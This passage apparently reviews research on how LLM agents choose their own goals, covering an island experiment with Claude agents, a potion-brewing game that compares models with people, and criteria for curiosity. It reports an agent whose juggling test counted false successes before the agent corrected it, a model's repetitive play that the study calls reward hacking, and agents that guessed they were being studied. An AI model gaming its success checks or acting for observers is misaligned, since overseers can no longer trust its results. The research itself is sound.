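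The thirteen agents started from the same state but spent their time very differently. Eight reached the Spire, one of them in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Four built a tower of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform, but in each of twenty-five consecutive hours it used the cubes to draw a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

The designers fixed what was physically possible, but the model supplied most of the goal space by giving the same few objects many meanings. One agent arranged the cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in the place of the hour hand. Agents also made up their own tests of success. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, counted ten successful rounds and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried fifty rounds and noticed that they took 2.4 seconds in total, less than the 2.6 seconds or so that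 a single throw takes to come down. The program had been catching most of the cubes just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again with stricter rules.

The robot arm could not have done this, since it can't question its goal-achievement functions. But the agent corrected its test of whether it was juggling, which is different from asking whether juggling was worth the time.

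Eko had operational independence because nobody gave it goals while it ran, but the experimenters pressured it to keep finding something to do. Without the hourly restarts, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The experimenters also instructed Eko not to waste time on endless exchanges with the program.

### Whether experience shaped the choices

Self-selection also requires the agent's goals to depend on its experience. The experimenters did show that Eko learned from its thirty hours. They gave the thirteen experienced agents and thirteen new agents with blank notes one hour on each of four set tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. When the task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents built at least three, compared with two of the new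 ones. The groups did about equally well at building the tallest single tower. The model's weights were the same throughout, so any learning had to be in the notes.

Editing the notes confirmed this. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. When the experimenters erased every mention of this trick from agent 2's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks did not change. Agent 1 had discovered that it could throw a cube much higher in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. Agent 7 had written that it should stack cubes by throwing them, and erasing this false belief helped it. The experimenters selected three agents for these edits, and the five runs of each version repeated the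 test on the same history.

In all these tests, however, the experimenters chose the goals. The results show that the notes carry skills, but not that they influence what Eko decides to do when it is free to choose. The differences between the thirteen agents don't show such an influence either, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The agents would have differed somewhat even if they had never read their notes.

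The agents' own records are better evidence. Each hour, agent 12 looked through its list of finished figures and chose one that wasn't there, so a different list would probably have led to a different figure. It had also noted that jumping barely lifts its body, marked this as verified, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Other agents regularly climbed by jumping. The note mentions climbing, so climbing was in agent 12's goal space, but the agent didn't choose it because it had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own experience. Unlike the arm in *CURIOUS*, agent 12 had no fixed share of random choices that might have made it try climbing again.

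This looks like self-selection by an agent whose history happened to mislead it. A direct test would be to erase the note about jumping, give agent 12 no task, and see whether it starts to climb. The experimenters edited other agents' notes and measured only how well those agents performed set tasks.

### Taking away the instruction to be curious

In the main runs, the designers supplied Eko's standard of worth in words. In a file called SOUL.md, they wrote that Eko was naturally curious, got bored easily, and loved exploring and learning new things. The system prompt instructed Eko to embody this character, and SOUL.md included an instruction not to change the file.

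To test how much the file mattered, the experimenters ran five more agents without it. They also shortened their addition to the system prompt to a few lines, which said that the folder would persist and where to find the instructions for acting on the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that Claude Opus 4.7 will build, climb and experiment without being told that it is curious.

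But the measure was coarse. A language model read each agent's final notes and ticked off activities on a fixed list. An agent that tried every activity once and then drew figures for twenty-nine hours could get the same ticks as one that divided its time evenly, so the file may have changed the agents' preferences without changing this count.

Many other influences also stayed in place. The templates for the memory files asked the agent to record techniques, mark its hypotheses as such and note what would confirm or refute them, which is nearly the same as asking it to experiment. The programming assistant has its own standard prompt, and stacking is an obvious thing to do on an island with twelve loose cubes. Most importantly, the model had been trained on human writing, in which people build towers and go bowling, and Anthropic had shaped its character. If the criterion was in the weights,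 removing the file could not remove it. Whether a trained standard can be the agent's own is a separate question.

The experimenters also gave the full instructions, including the file, to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. So the description of a curious character was not enough to produce the behaviour, and it seems to have been unnecessary for Claude. This suggests that the difference came from the models' training, although part of it may be due to the different programming assistant each model ran in.

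Eko may also have had some idea of what the experimenters wanted. In early runs, before the experimenters had isolated the agents properly, some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. An agent that suspects it is being studied might choose activities it expects to interest the people watching, and their wishes would then be part of its criterion.

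Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) relied much more heavily on instructions in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which could read, write and list files. Before each run, their program told the model to write itself a task, and the system prompt encouraged it to be curious about its surroundings. Over several runs without a task from a user, it generated tasks to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognise square numbers.

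Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in such models' training data. So the training supplied the goal space and probably the preference for some goals over others, while the program required the agent to have a goal. The agent looked around its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck reading the same ones. Memory failures largely accounted for memory's effect on its choices. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it was liable to set itself the same task again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it.

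The agent also did not recognise the source code in its folder as its own, so it could answer questions about "the agent" whose code it was, but not the same kind of question about itself. Self-government seems to require this recognition. A reflective arm that reads its engineer's notes has to understand that they are about its own criterion before it can accept or reject that criterion. Nachkov and colleagues report these observations without counts, and the model was so small that the results are little evidence of what larger models can do.

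### Six potions

Giving every agent the same options makes it easier to study how each one chooses. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player picks one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. After some practice, players had 144 turns on which they could choose any potion. They then took an unannounced test on all the recipes. The people earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

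Each model played a text version of the game fifty times, with a record of all earlier turns in the prompt. One of them, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. The designers supplied the goal space and the test of success, but left the way of selecting goals and the standard of worth to the players.

| Player | Repeated the previous goal | Variety of goals | Success while choosing freely | Success in the final test |
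|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Centaur | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Variety here is the entropy of a player's choices, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The human average of 1.67 is equivalent to dividing turns evenly among about five potions, and a value of 0.12 is equivalent to using little more than one.

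GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its median score in the final test was one sixth, as expected from a player who knows one of the six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion but almost never brewed it correctly. Neither model was following learning progress, since their success rates hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, though its success rates varied less between runs than people's did between individuals.

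GPT-5 usually repeated what had worked, so if it had found another recipe first, it would probably have repeated that one. In all fifty runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite was whichever potion came first on the list, so its choices seem to have depended on the list's order and hardly at all on its own record.

People chose goals differently. An earlier study of the same players, *Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning* (2024), attributes their choices to latent learning progress, meaning progress that doesn't yet show in results. Someone who rules out three recipes has made progress even if every flask has stayed empty, but the arm's formula would show none. People worked through the possible recipes in order about thirteen times on average, while every model did so fewer than four times.

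Changing the prompt helped only a little. When Molinaro and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step, GPT-5 became even more repetitive, repeating its previous potion on 98% of turns. Qwen's variety rose from 0.20 to 0.73, still far below the human level, while Gemini began to switch more often than people do. Telling the models that they were students in a study for course credit barely changed GPT-5 or Qwen, but it made Gemini go through the six potions in a fixed cycle about ten times per run, compared with twice for people. GPT-5.4, which is newer than the models in the main comparison, also repeated its previous goal on 84% of turns when it played the original game in a web browser.

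Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. GPT-5 might also have interpreted the game's purpose differently, since the prompt describes a potion-making game. It chose badly only if the point was to learn. If the point was to fill flasks, it chose extremely well and the people wasted many of their turns.

In a second game, the prompt did state the standard, which was to score as many points as possible. Players filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost their catch if they switched. People tend to stick with a net for too long. GPT-5 stuck with its nets even longer, but it still filled about 37, compared with 39 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in thirty of its forty runs. So GPT-5 could change goals fairly sensibly when the prompt gave it a standard, which suggests that its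 single potion in the first game reflected its own standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with its first choice in both games, which looks more like a fault in how it selects goals. These are only guesses, because the games differ in many other ways.

### Whether any of these agents is curious

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents merely sample rather than explore out of curiosity. For any given context, a model's weights fix the probability of each next word. Sampling more randomly, generating many answers and keeping the best, or adding documents to the context does not improve the agent's understanding of its surroundings. They propose four conditions for calling an agent curious, and a fifth for agents that have no question to start from.

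1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. What it observes during the task improves those predictions.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement remains available after the context has gone.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

They imagine two agents studying a new material, only the second of which is curious in their sense. The first thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The second works out which experiment it would learn the most from, runs it, revises its hypotheses and uses them to plan the next experiment.

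Several systems that their developers call curious fail the first condition, because they reward a model for producing varied or surprising text, which reveals nothing about the world. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the programs it writes, fails the third because it reuses what has worked but doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it. Amayuelas and colleagues think that WorldLLM meets the first four. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after new observations, and uses its prediction errors to guide what it does next. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five conditions.

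They also answer three objections. The first is that a model already learns as its context fills up, because its predictions improve. They accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that such learning doesn't by itself guide the choice of actions and is lost with the context. The second is that agents with tools interact with the world. They reply that an agent can interact without learning anything. The third is that developers change a model's weights by reinforcement learning. They agree, but reply that developers usually do this before deployment, too early for the changes to reflect what the agent has just seen.

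Eko is a difficult case for this argument. Agent 9 noticed how high its mid-jump throws went and guessed that a cube inherits the thrower's velocity. It predicted that a cube thrown while the agent was falling would not go as high as one thrown from the ground, tried this, and measured peaks of 8.07 and 8.77 units. It then wrote the result down for later sessions. Nobody had asked it to study throwing, so it seems to have met all five conditions on this occasion. The edits to other agents' notes also resemble the test that Amayuelas and colleagues suggest for the fourth condition, in which knowledge should survive if the agent loses its context but not if it loses its stored records.

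The third condition is the hardest to establish. The test Amayuelas and colleagues propose would require switching off Eko's interest in learning, and nobody knows where in Claude's weights to find such an interest. Agent 9 may have tested the falling throw because it wanted to know the answer, or because in human writing an experiment usually follows a surprising result.

Curiosity is also only one possible standard of worth. A woman who spends every weekend arranging stones in her garden may learn little from it and still be following a standard of her own. Agent 12, with its twenty-five figures, could therefore fail the test for curiosity and still determine its own goals. WorldLLM, by contrast, can be curious by the first four conditions without governing itself, because its designers decided that it should act on its prediction errors. The fifth condition comes closer to self-government,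 because Amayuelas and colleagues want an open-ended agent to create even its own measure of success.

### Varying one component at a time

None of these experiments changes one component of a free agent while holding the other two fixed. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 changes which goals the agent thinks of, which it prefers and how it picks among them. In the island experiment, the experimenters removed the curiosity file and most of the system prompt together. The potion game holds the goal space fixed, but telling a model to act like a student could change what it values, how it selects goals, or both.

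A better experiment would have Eko write the parts down. Each hour, it could list twenty goals and score them from 0 to 10 by a standard in a separate file, and a small program would pick one with probability proportional to its score. Because everything Eko learns is in its folder, the experimenters could let several agents play freely for ten hours, then copy each folder many times and treat the copies differently, which is impossible with people.

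| What changes | What stays the same | What should happen if the parts are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | The copies differ only by chance |
| Goal space: the experimenters delete all climbing goals | Notes, scores of the other goals, drawing rule | Climbing stops, and the other goals keep their proportions |
| Sampler: the program draws evenly | Notes, list, scores | A goal that scores 2 comes up as often as one that scores 8 |
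| Criterion: "prefer what leaves the island tidy" replaces "prefer what you can learn from" | Notes, list, drawing rule | The same goals get new scores and new shares |
| History: the experimenters erase one belief, such as agent 12's about jumping | Other notes, list, standard, drawing rule | Scores change mainly for goals that the belief affects |

The last change tests self-selection, which the island experiment does not. Some copies should also get the original standard in different words, because language models can respond to a change in wording even when the meaning stays the same. The comparison should treat each original agent, not each copy, as one unit, because copies of the same agent share a single history.

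If a copy gets the goal of stacking cubes but keeps returning to drawing sailboats, the written parts aren't the ones that matter. The procedure also forces the agent to have goals, as Nachkov and colleagues' program does, so some copies should continue without the procedure for comparison.

To learn anything about self-government, the experimenters would have to give Eko the same kind of test as the reflective arm. They could let it edit the file that contains its standard, tell it who wrote the file and why, and start some copies with the standard of learning, others with tidiness, and others with something pointless, such as keeping the cubes as far east as possible. If the copies kept whatever standard they were given, the test would provide no evidence that they had one of their own. If copies of all the agents changed their files towards the same standard, it would most likely come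 from their shared training. But if copies of agent 9 returned to one standard and copies of agent 12 to another, and swapping their notes reversed the pattern, then each agent's history would have shaped its standard for choosing as well as its choices.
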